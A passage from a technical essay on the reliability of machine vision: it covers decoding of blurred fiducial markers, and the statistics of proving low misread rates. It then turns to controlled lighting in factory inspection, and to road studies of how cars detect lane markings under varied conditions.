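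The researchers' own BlobBoards are printed fields of hundreds of soft dots, which a trained network recognises by the pattern around each dot. The detector found 80% of the boards when they were uncovered and 69% when half of each board was covered. But it took about 2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while AprilTag took 0.11 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Blur has a similar threshold. In simulations for *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026), the detector found every standard ArUco marker until the blur exceeded 10% of the marker's width, or 1 centimetre for a 10-centimetre marker. A vehicle passing at 2 metres per second travels 1 centimetre in 5 milliseconds, so the camera's exposure has to be shorter than that. A site owner can keep blur below the threshold by installing brighter lamps, which allow shorter exposures, or by slowing the vehicles.

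Machine learning can help where a site can't be changed. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Motion-Blurred QR Codes*, took 955 blurred photographs with four camera models. When ordinary decoding fails, their method uses two small neural networks to estimate how the code moved during the exposure, refines the estimate with a search, and then reverses the blur with an explicit calculation. It recovered the right message from 93.1% of the photographs, compared with 83.6% for the best network that sharpened the image directly.

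The motion estimate doesn't have to be exact. In one simulated picture, a code had moved by four cells. The decoders still read it when the program overestimated the movement by 80%, but failed when the program underestimated it by about 65%.

*Robust and Accurate Pose Estimation for In-Space Robotic Manufacturing* (2026) reports detection rates of 99% for a learned method and 64% for classical ones in tests with dim light, glare, shadow and markers partly outside the picture. These conditions were chosen to be difficult, so the gap does not apply to a well-lit site.

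Tests in darkness provide weaker evidence. *CLEAR-IR* (2025) uses a network to remove a projected dot pattern from infrared images so that the ordinary ArUco detector can read the markers. The detector read none of the six test markers in the raw infrared images. But it read five in dark colour images brightened with a much older method, so the network could improve on that result by at most one marker.

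### Learned finders with a hand-defined code check

A neural network can learn to propose where a marker might be, without anyone specifying how to recognise one. A hand-written program can then read the bits from the original picture and compare them with the codebook, so the codebook's guarantee for tags with up to two wrong bits still holds.

The network still affects the rate of false tags, because that rate depends on how many shapes it proposes. Engineers can measure or cap that number. Markers that the network misses become no-reads, which the code check can't prevent.

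The argument is weaker when a network changes the picture before decoding. A network trained to produce sharp codes might turn an unclear patch into the wrong cells, and its mistakes might resemble valid codes more often than random errors would. The code check then tests the network's version of the label. Zeng and colleagues limit this risk by using their networks only to estimate motion. They also accept a message only if at least two of three decoders agree, but the decoders work from the same restored picture, so their errors may not be independent. They accepted no wrong messages in about 889 successful reads, which still leaves an upper bound on the misread rate of about one in 300.

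A code check protects only the marker's number. *A Semantic Communication Approach to Fiducial Marker Processing in 5G-Enabled Edge SLAM* (Radovanovic, Ninkovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the classical AprilTag 2 detector to find and decode a tag, then a network to locate 16 points on it. An error by the network cannot change the number, but it can shift the robot's calculated position without failing the code check. This method also can't recover a blurred tag that the classical detector missed.

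Some systems also use learning to identify markers. *DeepArUco++* uses neural networks to find markers, refine their corners and decode them. BlobBoards have no code. Their program accepts a board if at least half of its matched dots score 0.6 or more for similarity to the reference pattern. Genuine boards had median scores of 0.73 to 0.97, while false matches had medians of 0.07 to 0.37.

That gap is wide, and none of the 1,346 identifications was wrong. But that result only limits the error rate to at most about one in 450, and the task was easier because every board in the reference collection was present in every picture. Engineers also have no way to count the scenes that would score above 0.6, whereas they can count exactly how many bit patterns a reader with a codebook would accept.

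*About an Automating Annotation Method for Robot Markers* (2026) uses a classical detector to read each marker's number and position. These readings become the labels on images used to train a learned detector, so no one has to label the images by hand.

### How many reads a safety target would take

Tests alone can't show that a reader meets the error rates that safety standards require. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four integrity levels. At the third, a function in continuous use must average less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours.

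A warehouse vehicle that reads one marker a second makes 3,600 readings an hour. If every misread is dangerous and the limit is fewer than one dangerous misread in 10 million hours, fewer than one reading in 36 billion may be wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, a laboratory would need about 108 billion independent readings without a misread, which would take a camera 114 years at 30 readings a second. The Ohio test, by comparison, made 311,040 reads of Data Matrix symbols.

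Engineers therefore need to rely mainly on the mathematics of the code to estimate the misread rate. Tests can check the assumptions behind that mathematics with far fewer readings than they would need to measure the rate directly, for example by measuring how often neighbouring bits fail together on worn labels. A misread rate calculated from such measurements would still apply only to the kinds of wear and lighting that the testers included.

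## Factory inspection under controlled lighting

Unlike barcodes and fiducial markers, a machined pin or a vial of medicine carries no extra bits that a reader can check, so an inspection station depends entirely on its picture. Vanderbrug and Nagel (1979) surveyed early stations for the US National Bureau of Standards in *Image Pattern Recognition in Industrial Inspection*. They advised designers to view each part from a fixed place, in a known orientation and under controlled light. In SPIE's *Proceedings Volume 0728*, Steve Mersch quotes Douglas Goodman as saying that lighting matters more for machine inspection than for human inspection because detectors and programs can handle only a narrower range of brightness.

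### The ambiguity that each measure removes

A dark patch in a picture may be a hole, a shadow, a stain or dark material. Designers arrange the inspection station so that it can be only one of these.

When every part is held in the same position, each area of the image shows the same piece of the part. Bell Laboratories relied on this in a prototype for checking Western Electric's wire connectors, which were small plastic housings filled with sealant around a metal contact. The camera viewed every connector from the side, with light shining through it. The contact always appeared as a dark upside-down U, and the sealant always appeared in the same areas, so the brightness of those areas indicated whether there was enough. The prototype compared nine numbers with thresholds to determine whether each connector was good.

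A bright patch in the image may come from the station's lamp or from a window. Vision Systems Design's *How to select lighting and optics for Vision Systems* warns that lighting that works in the laboratory often fails on the factory floor, where ambient light fluctuates. An opaque box, or shroud, around the camera's view keeps ambient light out. Where a belt or robot leaves no room for a shroud, a filter that passes only the lamp's colour blocks some of it.

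With backlighting, a dark area in the image can only be something opaque, whatever its colour. The exact position of the part's edge remains somewhat uncertain, because an ordinary backlight shines in many directions and also lights the sides of the part. A collimated backlight, whose rays are nearly parallel, avoids this. Quality Magazine notes that such lamps are large, heavy and expensive, and that the camera's lens has to be at least as wide as the area it views.

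Low-angle light helps distinguish scratches from harmless stains, which can look alike under ordinary light. When the lamp sits close to the plane of a smooth surface, the surface reflects the light past the camera, while the edges of a scratch scatter some of it upward and appear bright. Machine Vision Direct's *Illumination techniques* compares this to headlights revealing small imperfections in a road. The method separates relief from colour, but dust also appears bright because it sits above the surface.

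A line in a picture may be a step in the surface or a painted mark, and a projected stripe of light can distinguish the two. If a lamp projects a thin sheet of light at an angle *θ* to the belt, the stripe shifts sideways by *h*/tan *θ* wherever the surface is higher by *h*, but paint doesn't shift it. At 45 degrees, a 20-millimetre step moves the stripe by 20 millimetres.

A telecentric lens accepts only rays that run parallel to its axis, so a part's apparent size stays the same as its distance from the camera changes. With an ordinary lens, a small part close to the camera can look the same size as a larger one farther away. A pin 10 millimetres wide and 200 millimetres from such a lens appears 0.05 millimetres wider if it moves 1 millimetre closer.

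### Consight

In the late 1970s General Motors wanted robots to pick parts off a moving belt. Backlighting would have given clean outlines, but in the company's patent, *Optical object locator*, Rossol, Olsztyn and colleagues (1978) objected that its special background requirements ruled out most practical uses. The parts also lay at random in what Holland, Rossol and colleagues (1980) called a "visually noisy environment" in *A Vision–Controlled Robot for Part Transfer*.

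The company's answer, Consight, used two lamps above the belt, one upstream and the other downstream. Each projected a thin sheet of light, and the sheets met in a single bright line across the belt. A camera directly above the line had one row of light-sensitive elements and was focused so narrowly that it responded only to light from that line.

When the belt was empty, every camera element was bright. A part intercepted both sheets of light above the belt, so the stripes fell on the part to either side of the line, where the camera could not see them, and the elements over the part went dark. A sensor on the belt sent a pulse after each small movement, for example every 3/16 of an inch (about 5 millimetres), and the computer stored one row of bright and dark elements per pulse. Together, the rows formed the part's outline.

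According to the patent, the method does not depend on the brightness, colour or reflectivity of the belt or the part. A grey casting on a grey belt gives the same outline as a white one, because an element is dark wherever the line of light did not reach the belt. The program still needs a threshold to separate belt lit by the line from everything else, but the designers control the line's brightness.

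A single lamp ahead of the part would have left the belt under the camera in shadow just after the part passed, and the computer would have mistaken the shadow for more of the part. A second lamp on the other side lit that stretch of belt.

The computer used the outline to calculate properties such as the area, centre, number of holes and direction of the long axis. A robot needs only the centre and direction to grip a straight pipe.

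The geometry also limits what the method can detect. If the sheets of light meet the belt at 45 degrees and the camera's view extends 2 millimetres to each side of the line, a washer 1 millimetre thick shifts the stripes by only 1 millimetre. The stripes stay in view, so the washer looks like empty belt. At the same angle, a hole in a casting 20 millimetres thick has to be at least 40 millimetres long in the direction of travel for the light to reach all of the belt beneath it. A failure of both lamps is easier to notice, because every element goes dark and the belt appears completely covered.

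Baumann and Wilmshurst (1982), in *Vision system sorts castings at General Motors Canada*, describe the first production use, in an Ontario foundry. The system used three robots to sort up to six kinds of casting at up to 1,400 an hour. That rate doesn't measure how often the system missorted castings. A survey by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) estimated that fewer than 50 sophisticated industrial vision systems were in use in mid-1982, alongside about 1,000 simple line-scan inspection systems.

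### From pixels to pass or fail

Suppose a drawing specifies a steel pin with a diameter of 10.000 ± 0.020 millimetres. A camera with a telecentric lens and a collimated backlight spreads 2,000 pixels across 20 millimetres, so each pixel covers 0.010 millimetres. The tolerance is only two pixels either way.

The program locates each edge to a fraction of a pixel, because counting whole dark pixels would use up much of that margin. If the background has a grey value of 200 and the pin has a value of 30, an edge pixel with a value of 149 is 30% covered by the pin, because (200 − 149)/(200 − 30) = 0.3. If the program finds the left edge at 412.3 pixels and the right edge at 1,413.9, the diameter is 1,001.6 pixels, or 10.016 millimetres, and the pin passes.

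Measuring the same pin again would give a slightly different result. Noise and vibration might shift the measured position of each edge by about 0.2 pixels (one standard deviation). If the two edges vary independently, the measured diameter varies by √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 pixels, or about 3 micrometres. A pin 3 micrometres too wide would then pass 16% of the time.

The factory can accept fewer bad pins by narrowing the range that passes, but it then throws away more good ones. How many more depends on the diameters of the pins it makes. Suppose the true diameters average 10.000 millimetres with a standard deviation of 8 micrometres, and both the diameters and the measuring errors follow a bell curve. About 12,400 pins in a million are then out of tolerance.

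| Measuring spread | Accepted range (mm) | Bad pins accepted | Good pins rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 µm | 9.980 to 10.020 | 3,100 | 10,000 |
| 3 µm | 9.986 to 10.014 | 80 | 89,000 |
| 1.5 µm | 9.983 to 10.017 | 50 | 24,000 |

With the limits from the drawing, the station misses a quarter of the bad pins. Tightening each limit by 6 micrometres nearly eliminates the misses but makes the station reject 9% of the good pins, including the one that measured 10.016. Better measurement reduces both misses and false rejections. Averaging four pictures would halve the spread if their errors are independent.

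The calculation also assumes that a pixel covers 10 micrometres. An error of 0.1% in the scale would shift every reading of this pin by 10 micrometres, half the tolerance, and averaging would not reveal it. Engineers therefore photograph a target of known size. In *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion*, Krishnaraj and Chopade (2026) put a precision target exactly where the part would sit at a Bosch plant and used it to convert limits from millimetres to pixels.

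Vanderbrug and Nagel describe a Hitachi machine that worked with even less margin. It checked master plates for the perforated masks in colour television tubes. Each pixel covered 7 micrometres, and the limit for most defects was 10 micrometres.

### Repeat runs, seeded defects and human inspectors

A repeatability study measures how much a station's readings vary when it measures the same part repeatedly. Engineers remove and reload the part before each pass so that the handling varies as it would in production. Thirty passes give only a rough estimate of the spread. If they show a spread of 3 micrometres, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 4.0 micrometres. A constant error does not show up in the spread, so engineers also have to measure a pin of known diameter.

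For defects that cannot be measured as a dimension, factories use a seeded test, running products known to be good or bad through the station. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) reports a seeded test on strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. The pharmaceutical client supplied 141 defective strips and 120 good ones, and the machine inspected each strip ten times. A strip counted as correctly classified if at least seven of the ten results were right.

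The seven-in-ten rule is lenient towards unreliable detection. A defect that the machine detects only 70% of the time still has a 65% chance of being counted as correctly classified. Ferrari and colleagues report final scores of 96.8% for defective strips and 96.0% for good ones. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of strips, so they may be averages over runs rather than results of this rule.

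A test set with more bad products than good ones also makes it hard to see how many good products a machine would reject in production. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a Bosch production dataset of about 1.2 million examples, 0.6% of them anomalous. At that defect rate, a machine with the vial scores that inspected 100,000 products would catch about 581 of the 600 bad ones and reject nearly 4,000 good ones.

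The client required the machine to do at least as well as human inspectors on the same set. This was a sensible standard, since people get tired and overlook things. Ferrari and colleagues do not give the inspectors' score, however. Hitachi's machine for inspecting television masks had reportedly performed as well as skilled inspectors, but no figures were given for that comparison either.

Small samples also limit the results in electronics. *Towards Pixel-Wise Anomaly Location for High-Resolution PCBA via Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction* (2025) tested a learned detector for assembled circuit boards. The detector found more than 92% of the real defects, and more than 92% of the defects it reported were real. It raised one false alarm on 50 defect-free images, which is consistent with a long-run false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

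### Where rules gave way to learning

*Prospects For Industrial Vision* (1978) listed the inspection of surface flaws among the tasks that industrial systems of the time could not do, and attributed this to a lack of adequate ways to represent reflectance and texture. The NIST survey likewise found that most potential applications could not be reduced to silhouettes because of texture and other real-life factors.

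Handling vials produces bubbles in the liquid, and a bubble can resemble a foreign particle. According to Ferrari and colleagues, rules built from thresholds and pattern matching often fail to distinguish the two, and engineers have to tune the rules to a specific product and camera setup.

An alternative is a network trained only on good vials. It was trained on 2.8 million small pictures to compress each one into 64 numbers and then redraw it. Because the training pictures contained no defects, the network redraws defects badly. For example, it redrew a burn mark on one vial as a bubble. The program compares the original picture with the redrawn one and rejects the vial if they differ by more than a threshold. Engineers don't have to list the possible defects, but they still need some defective samples to set the threshold.

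Anomaly detection methods score nearly perfectly on MVTec AD, an older public dataset from the German software company MVTec. It contains 5,354 images of objects and surfaces taken under controlled conditions. Researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random good one; guessing gives 50%. In *Kaputt*, Hofer (2025) cites a best AUROC of 99.9% on this dataset, but says that the same kind of method struggles with the varied goods in retail warehouses.

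Some of the success of learned defect detectors comes from controlled backgrounds, which also help hand-defined vision. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds in the images with random textures and left the objects and their defects unchanged, the detectors' scores fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points.

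*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced harder cases, including transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects and changes in lighting. The best methods averaged less than 60% on a measure of how well they outline defects.

Lighting seems to explain only part of the difficulty. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) tested two versions of one detector on the new dataset, comparing images of the same kinds of object under different lighting. Underexposure lowered the AUROC by 2.6 to 4.0 points, another lighting change lowered it by 1.7 to 5.1 points, and overexposure raised it slightly. A shroud would therefore help such a detector, but it would not make transparent or overlapping objects easier to inspect.

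Factories use machine-learned inspection, usually in engineered surroundings. Vision Systems Design's *Automotive manufacturing* describes Porsche's AI-based paint inspection, which projects patterns of light onto the car body and photographs the reflections. The vial machine uses a telecentric lens and grips and moves every strip the same way.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory deployment in which robots assembled motors. In tests, a simple heuristic based on how the cables were inserted detected 78% of soldering failures. The paper suggests replacing this heuristic with a classifier for solder joints, and says that periodic human inspection is still necessary for soldering failures and unforeseen anomalies.

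### Dimensions and appearance

Machine vision systems still measure diameters with hand-defined rules because the part's drawing already defines what is acceptable. A pin's edge is where it blocks the light, a reference target links pixels to millimetres, and repeat measurements show how reliable the result is. A learned classifier would have to learn this arithmetic from examples, and its errors would be harder to bound. Software for measuring car parts still works this way. MVTec describes a station where two robots move cameras around a car's underbody tray, which passes only if each measurement is within tolerance.

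"Looks defective" has no such definition and depends on the judgement of inspectors, who can reject a flaw they have never seen before. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) draws a similar line between inspection with a computer-aided design (CAD) model of the part and inspection without one, where a learned representation of normal appearance replaces explicit geometry. As a practical test, Vanderbrug and Nagel suggested in 1979 that an inspection procedure will probably be hard to automate if a technically competent newcomer finds the manual version hard to understand.

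Part of a cosmetic judgement can still be written as a rule. Krishnaraj and Chopade inspect fuel-injector needles, on which small marks in the polished surface are acceptable if they do not affect the seal. Two networks detect defects in 36 pictures taken around each needle. When a single detection was enough to reject a needle, the station caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones (57.6%).

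Krishnaraj and Chopade then added ten hand-written rules from the plant's existing quality standards. For instance, a single mark is acceptable near the sealing line if it is smaller than 18 by 18 pixels, and elsewhere on the lower part of the seat if it is smaller than 28 by 28. With the same detections from the networks, false rejects fell to 30, or 10.9%, mostly because of the limits on size, type and place. The station still caught all 104 bad needles, a result compatible with missing up to about 2.8% of them in the long run.

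The rules apply exact limits to sizes that the network only estimates. The network draws a box around each mark, and on average the overlap between this box and the correct one was 71% of the area the two cover together. If the box is off by the same proportion in width and height, a mark 28 pixels wide may measure anything from about 24 to 33. For the steel pin, the error was a fraction of a pixel. Engineers could tighten the limits to allow for the network's errors, but they would first have to measure how those errors vary between kinds of mark.

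## Road measurements of lane-marking detection

A camera that measures a car's distance from the painted lines moves with the car and relies on light from the sun or the headlamps, whereas a factory camera can be kept still and shielded from daylight. Early lane trackers compensated by using assumptions about the road, most of which held because highway engineers had built roads to suit human drivers.

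### What the first trackers counted as a lane

A common early definition of a lane was the space between two bright, parallel bands of known width, on a flat road that bends only gently. Each part of the definition gives a program something to check. Suppose a level camera is at height *h* above a flat road. A line of painted width *w* that appears *y* pixels below the horizon should then be

*y* × *w*/*h*

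pixels wide. For a 10-centimetre line and a camera 1.2 metres up, that is 10 pixels at 120 pixels below the horizon and 2 pixels at 24. The program can reject a bright patch that is much too wide, such as a puddle reflecting the sky. The distance between the lines obeys the same formula, so a lane 3.6 metres wide should span 360 pixels where the line is 10 pixels wide. On a hill the formula gives the wrong widths, because the road ahead is higher or lower than the road under the car.

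### RALPH

RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler) could use anything that ran along the road, such as ruts, oil drips down the middle of a lane or tyre tracks in snow, so it needed neither paint nor a known line width. Pomerleau (1997), who designed it, explains how it works in a patent, *System and method for estimating lateral position*.

The program first turns the camera's slanted view into an overhead one. It selects a trapezoid in the picture whose top and bottom edges span the same width of road, perhaps 3.7 metres. The bottom edge might be 300 pixels wide and the top edge 100. The top edge lies where the car will be in 2.5 seconds, or 67 metres ahead at 60 miles per hour. The program then averages blocks of pixels to fill a grid of 32 columns and 30 rows. Lines that converged in the camera's view are now parallel if the road is flat.

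The program then finds the curvature. On a bend of radius *r*, a line *n* metres ahead is shifted sideways by about *n*²/(2*r*). With a radius of 1,000 metres, the shift is 0.45 metres at 30 metres ahead and 1.8 metres at 60, or about 4 and 16 columns of the grid. The program tests nine radii, usually the one that worked for the previous picture and four on either side of it. For each radius, it shifts every row back by the calculated amount and adds up the brightness in each column.

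The right radius straightens the line, which produces sharp jumps between columns. If a white line is one column wide, the right radius puts all 30 of its pixels in one column and none in the next. A wrong radius may spread them over 15 columns, about two in each, so the jumps nearly disappear. For each radius, the program adds up the five largest differences between neighbouring columns, and it keeps the radius with the highest total. If that radius is at the end of the range, it tries more radii.

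The program still has to find how far the car is from the middle of the lane. It slides the current column sums left and right, in steps of, for example, one centimetre, until they best match a template it recorded while the car was centred. The size of the slide is the car's offset. The program updates the template gradually as the car drives. For sudden changes in the road, such as new asphalt, it prepares another template from the top rows of the grid, which show the road just ahead.

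Pomerleau suggests using the sharpness score as a measure of confidence, since a low score means that nothing in view looks like a road. A high score is less informative, because a long tar seam that slowly drifts out of the lane also produces sharp columns. The template is also accurate only if the car was centred when the program recorded it.

### Dickmanns's tracking by prediction

Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich, whose vehicles were steering themselves on the autobahn in the mid-1980s, relied more on prediction. Their program continuously estimated the car's position in the lane, its heading and the road's curvature. It used equations for the car's motion to predict where the lane edges would appear in the next picture, searched for them there, and corrected its estimates based on the difference between the predicted and observed positions.

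A Kalman filter sets the size of the correction by weighting the prediction and the measurement according to how uncertain each is. For example, if the program predicts an offset of 0.30 metres with an uncertainty of 0.05 metres, and the picture gives 0.50 metres with an uncertainty of 0.10 metres, the new estimate is 0.34 metres. The prediction gets four times the weight of the measurement because the weights are inversely proportional to the square of the uncertainty.

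RALPH uses the previous picture mainly to choose which radii to try. Dickmanns's program carries the whole estimate forward, so it can get past a gap in the paint or a single bad picture. This works because highway engineers make curvature change gradually and a car can't jump sideways. But once the program has locked onto a wrong line, it searches for the next edge close to that line and may keep following it.

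### Across the United States in 1995

RALPH replaced ALVINN, an earlier neural network from Carnegie Mellon that needed about two minutes of retraining when the road's appearance changed. A car at 55 miles per hour covers about 3 kilometres in that time. According to Jalopnik, Pomerleau abandoned ALVINN and built RALPH in the first months of 1995.

That July he and Todd Jochem took a converted Pontiac minivan from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Automated steering covered 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%, according to Automotive IQ's *Top Five*. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2015) rounds this to 2,800 of 2,850.

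The percentage covers steering only. The researchers worked the throttle and brake themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so it doesn't measure how well the car could keep a safe distance or stop for an obstacle. It also doesn't show how often they had to take the wheel. The 52 miles they steered could have been a few long stretches or many short ones. If each takeover had lasted half a mile, there would have been 104 of them, one every 27 miles. That rate is acceptable only if a driver is ready to take over.

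### Night, day and rain on a German motorway

Road authorities judge markings by how bright they look to people. For night driving, they measure retroreflectivity, which comes mostly from glass beads in the paint, in millicandelas per square metre per lux. They use a separate measure for daylight.

In *Machine detectability of road markings analysed with classical image processing techniques*, Biermeier, Kemper and colleagues (2025) tested whether these measures also predict how well simple image rules can find a line. They photographed nine 100-metre stretches of a German motorway in four conditions (dry by day, moist by day, dry at night and wet at night) and outlined the markings by hand.

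One of their scores extends the idea of the threshold on the backlit belt. They find the edge-strength threshold that keeps 80% of the pixels along the marking's edges, and the threshold that removes 99% of the edge pixels elsewhere on the road. The score is the first number divided by the second. If it is above 1, a single threshold can do both jobs, and a higher score leaves more room for error. The average scores were:

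| Marking | Day, dry | Night, dry | Night, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, flat | 6.0 | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| White, structured | 7.6 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| Yellow, for roadworks | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

White lines were easiest to detect on a dry night, because headlights light them up and leave most other things dark. A patch of fresh asphalt that produced false edges by day was not visible at night. Rain impaired the detection of flat lines the most, and the reflection of a traffic sign on the wet road added false edges. Structured markings, which consist of small lumps of plastic, drain better and were less affected by rain.

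For white lines on a dry night, retroreflectivity explained 76% to 91% of the variation in image contrast, though this is based on only 14 markings. High dry retroreflectivity did not guarantee a high score in the rain. A flat line with a dry retroreflectivity of 374 scored only 0.5 on the wet night, while a structured line with a value of 59 scored 1.7. The daylight measure did not predict image contrast. Among flat lines, those with higher contrast by the instrument had lower contrast in the images.

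### A Norwegian car and its dashboard

*Using ADAS to Future-Proof Roads* (2021) describes a study in which researchers drove one car over 200 kilometres of Norwegian road. The car's lane-departure warning system, a type of advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS), reported whether it detected the left line, the right line, both or neither. An instrument on the side of the car measured the right-hand line's retroreflectivity and contrast.

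A statistical model used these measurements, the car's speed and the daylight to predict whether the car would detect the line. It was right in 92% to 98% of cases. The paper concludes that contrast had a modest effect and retroreflectivity hardly any.

Both results are weaker than they seem. Speed was by far the best predictor, with a dividing line at 56 to 57 kilometres per hour. The paper attributes this to the instrument, which records by distance and so supplies little data at low speed. But many lane-departure systems switch on only above a set speed, and the dividing line is close to 35 miles per hour (56.3 kilometres per hour), so the model may partly have predicted whether the system was on.

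The conclusion about retroreflectivity depends on an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of detection change when a measurement rises by one unit. The ratio for retroreflectivity was close to 1, but one unit is a tiny step on a scale that runs into the hundreds. An odds ratio of 1.01 would still multiply the odds by 2.7 over 100 units. At night on county roads, retroreflectivity and contrast did distinguish the lines the car detected from those it missed.

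The paper also describes Swedish tests by Lundkvist and Fors. Their car detected about 99% of lines on main roads by day, 92% on wet nights, and 80% on minor roads by day, where many lines were worn or dirty. When the sun was low, detection fell to as little as 50%.

### Stripes, gaps and ramps in Minnesota and Texas

Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues (2024) ran the most varied tests, which they describe in *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, a report for Minnesota's transportation department. They used a research camera in Texas, a commercial Mobileye lane-detection camera in Minnesota, and four ordinary cars from the 2022 model year.

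On a closed course in Texas, researchers scored lane-detection programs from 0 to 1, deducting for both missed and false markings. At night, the programs scored 0.87 on 10-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps and 0.73 on the same dashes with 40-foot gaps. By day, the scores were 0.72 and 0.66. A line with a retroreflectivity of about 1,200 scored only slightly better at night than one of about 90, 0.82 against 0.79. The two lines were in the same pictures, on opposite sides of the car, so the more reflective one may have helped the programs find the other. Unexpectedly, 6-inch-wide lines scored slightly worse by day than 4-inch-wide lines.

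On a Texas highway, researchers compared ways of making white dashes stand out from pale concrete. White dashes followed by black ones scored 0.88 with the morning sun behind the car and 0.67 with the sun ahead. Plain white dashes scored 0.51 with the sun ahead.

Road crews near Moorhead, Minnesota, painted several dash patterns for the tests. The Mobileye camera's confidence was 0.96 or 0.97 almost everywhere, so confidence scores were no help in comparing the patterns. The camera's average daytime range was 98 metres for 20-foot dashes with 30-foot gaps and 89 metres for 10-foot dashes with 40-foot gaps.

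The four cars then drove through up to 37 sites around Minneapolis, by day and at night, with the driver's hands resting lightly on the wheel. In a 2025 summary, the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) reports no evidence that line width, dash pattern or contrast affected the cars. However, the cars lost track of some worn lines. They also drifted towards turn lanes and ramps, or drove into them, where no dotted line continued the edge of the lane across the opening. In measurements with the Mobileye camera, dotted lines significantly improved the car's position at exit ramps but had no significant effect at left-turn lanes, many of which had short openings on straight road.

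Some of the worst errors happened where the paint was easy to detect, so brighter markings would not have prevented them. At large intersections, some cars tried to follow dotted lines that crossed their path to guide traffic turning from the side road. Near a pavement test site on Interstate 94, the Tesla and one of the Toyotas followed an edge line towards barriers instead of crossing a dashed line to stay with the traffic.

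### Before and after repainting in Connecticut

Shaon, Orlova and Jackson (2024), in *Automated Vehicle and Pavement Marking Evaluation in Connecticut*, measured the same roads before, during and after repainting, because comparing different roads makes it hard to separate the effect of the paint from that of other road features. They recorded the markings' retroreflectivity, width, colour and contrast, and filmed the dashboards of eight cars to see when each showed a line as detected. For some routes they also compared two consecutive runs by the same car, which shows how much the results vary when the paint hasn't changed.

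This design removes differences between roads, but new paint can change width, colour, contrast and retroreflectivity at once, so the comparison measures the effect of repainting as a whole. A highway department can use that result to decide when to repaint, but it would need separate tests to choose between wider and brighter lines.

The films also show cars losing the line where its type or colour changed. In one case the dashboard took three seconds to show it again, and a car at 60 miles per hour travels 80 metres in that time. Other cars detected a pavement joint or a raised kerb as a painted line.

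### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers recorded. A dashboard shows a line as detected whether the camera tracks it for 98 metres or 89. Even 89 metres is 3.3 seconds of driving at 60 miles per hour, more than RALPH used, so the difference may never affect the steering. Counting failures at a few dozen sites can also easily miss small differences. If a car failed to detect one dash pattern at 2% of sites and another at 5%, 37 sites would produce about one failure with the first and two with the second.

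Detection also varies between cars. On two stretches of Interstate 35W in Minneapolis, one Toyota had trouble detecting the lines by day and at night, while the Ford and the Tesla drove normally. Researchers with only the Toyota might have blamed the markings. Biermeier and colleagues point out that testers can't see which image features a commercial system uses, so they can't tell from such a test why it failed to detect a line.

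Retroreflectivity measures how well a line reflects headlamp light back towards the vehicle, so there is little reason to expect it to predict detection by day. It also can't explain much of the variation in detection if all the lines reflect well. The lines painted for the tests near Moorhead had values from 291 to 425, whereas the white lines on the German motorway ranged from 38 to 531. Pike and colleagues recommend 6-inch lines partly because they expect a worn wide line to be easier to detect than a worn narrow one, but they had no worn 6-inch lines to test.

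These differences make the German and Minnesotan results compatible. Retroreflectivity can strongly affect the camera's picture at night without affecting whether the car detects the line, as long as the picture is much better than detection requires. The studies consistently show that worn lines cause failures, but not how worn a line can be before a car stops detecting it.

### What the US manual asks for

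The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* sets national rules for American signs and road markings. Its 11th edition, from December 2023, added a Part 5 on automated vehicles. Pike and colleagues explain that Part 5 offers guidance on what road agencies should consider to accommodate driving automation, such as 6-inch lines and uniform contrast markings, but does not oblige them to do anything.

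A 2020 draft of the manual would have required 6-inch lines on freeways and on all other roads with speed limits above 40 miles per hour. Agencies objected to the cost, and some warned that they might leave minor roads unmarked, so the Federal Highway Administration withdrew the requirement. The draft of Part 5 also suggested dashes at least 10 feet long with gaps of at most 30 feet, but the final version omits this suggestion.

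The manual also has binding rules. One requires dotted lines across exit ramps, where the cars in Minnesota tended to drift, but leaves them optional at entrance ramps. Another requires agencies to have a method for keeping retroreflectivity above a minimum. Pike and colleagues advise Minnesota to exceed that requirement and to maintain markings on roads it doesn't cover. The German measurements suggest another gap, since a flat line can be bright when dry and nearly useless on a wet night.

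### A marker without a code

A lane line helps a car find its position, as a fiducial marker does, but it carries far less information. Its colour and dash pattern indicate the type of line but don't identify the individual line. A robot can use an AprilTag's number to determine exactly where it is in a building, whereas the dashed white lines on either side of a middle lane look the same.

A line has no check digit either, so nothing in the marking itself reveals the mistake when a straight, bright pavement joint passes for paint. The nearest substitute is the width of the lane. If a lane should be 3.6 metres wide and the program mistakes a joint half a metre inside the lane for one of its lines, it measures 3.1 metres and can reject the result. But lanes widen at ramps, so the limits have to be loose. The check also fails when both lines are wrong together. If a road crew shifts a lane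 by a metre and leaves traces of the old paint, the old lines are still 3.6 metres apart and pass the check. Ink spread can defeat a barcode's check digit in a similar way.

Lane lines also carry no information about whether they are out of date. When a warehouse takes down a tag, it can delete the tag's number from its codebook, and the reader will then reject any copy left on a wall. A road authority can only remove the paint, and traces may remain. Someone may also alter the lines on purpose.

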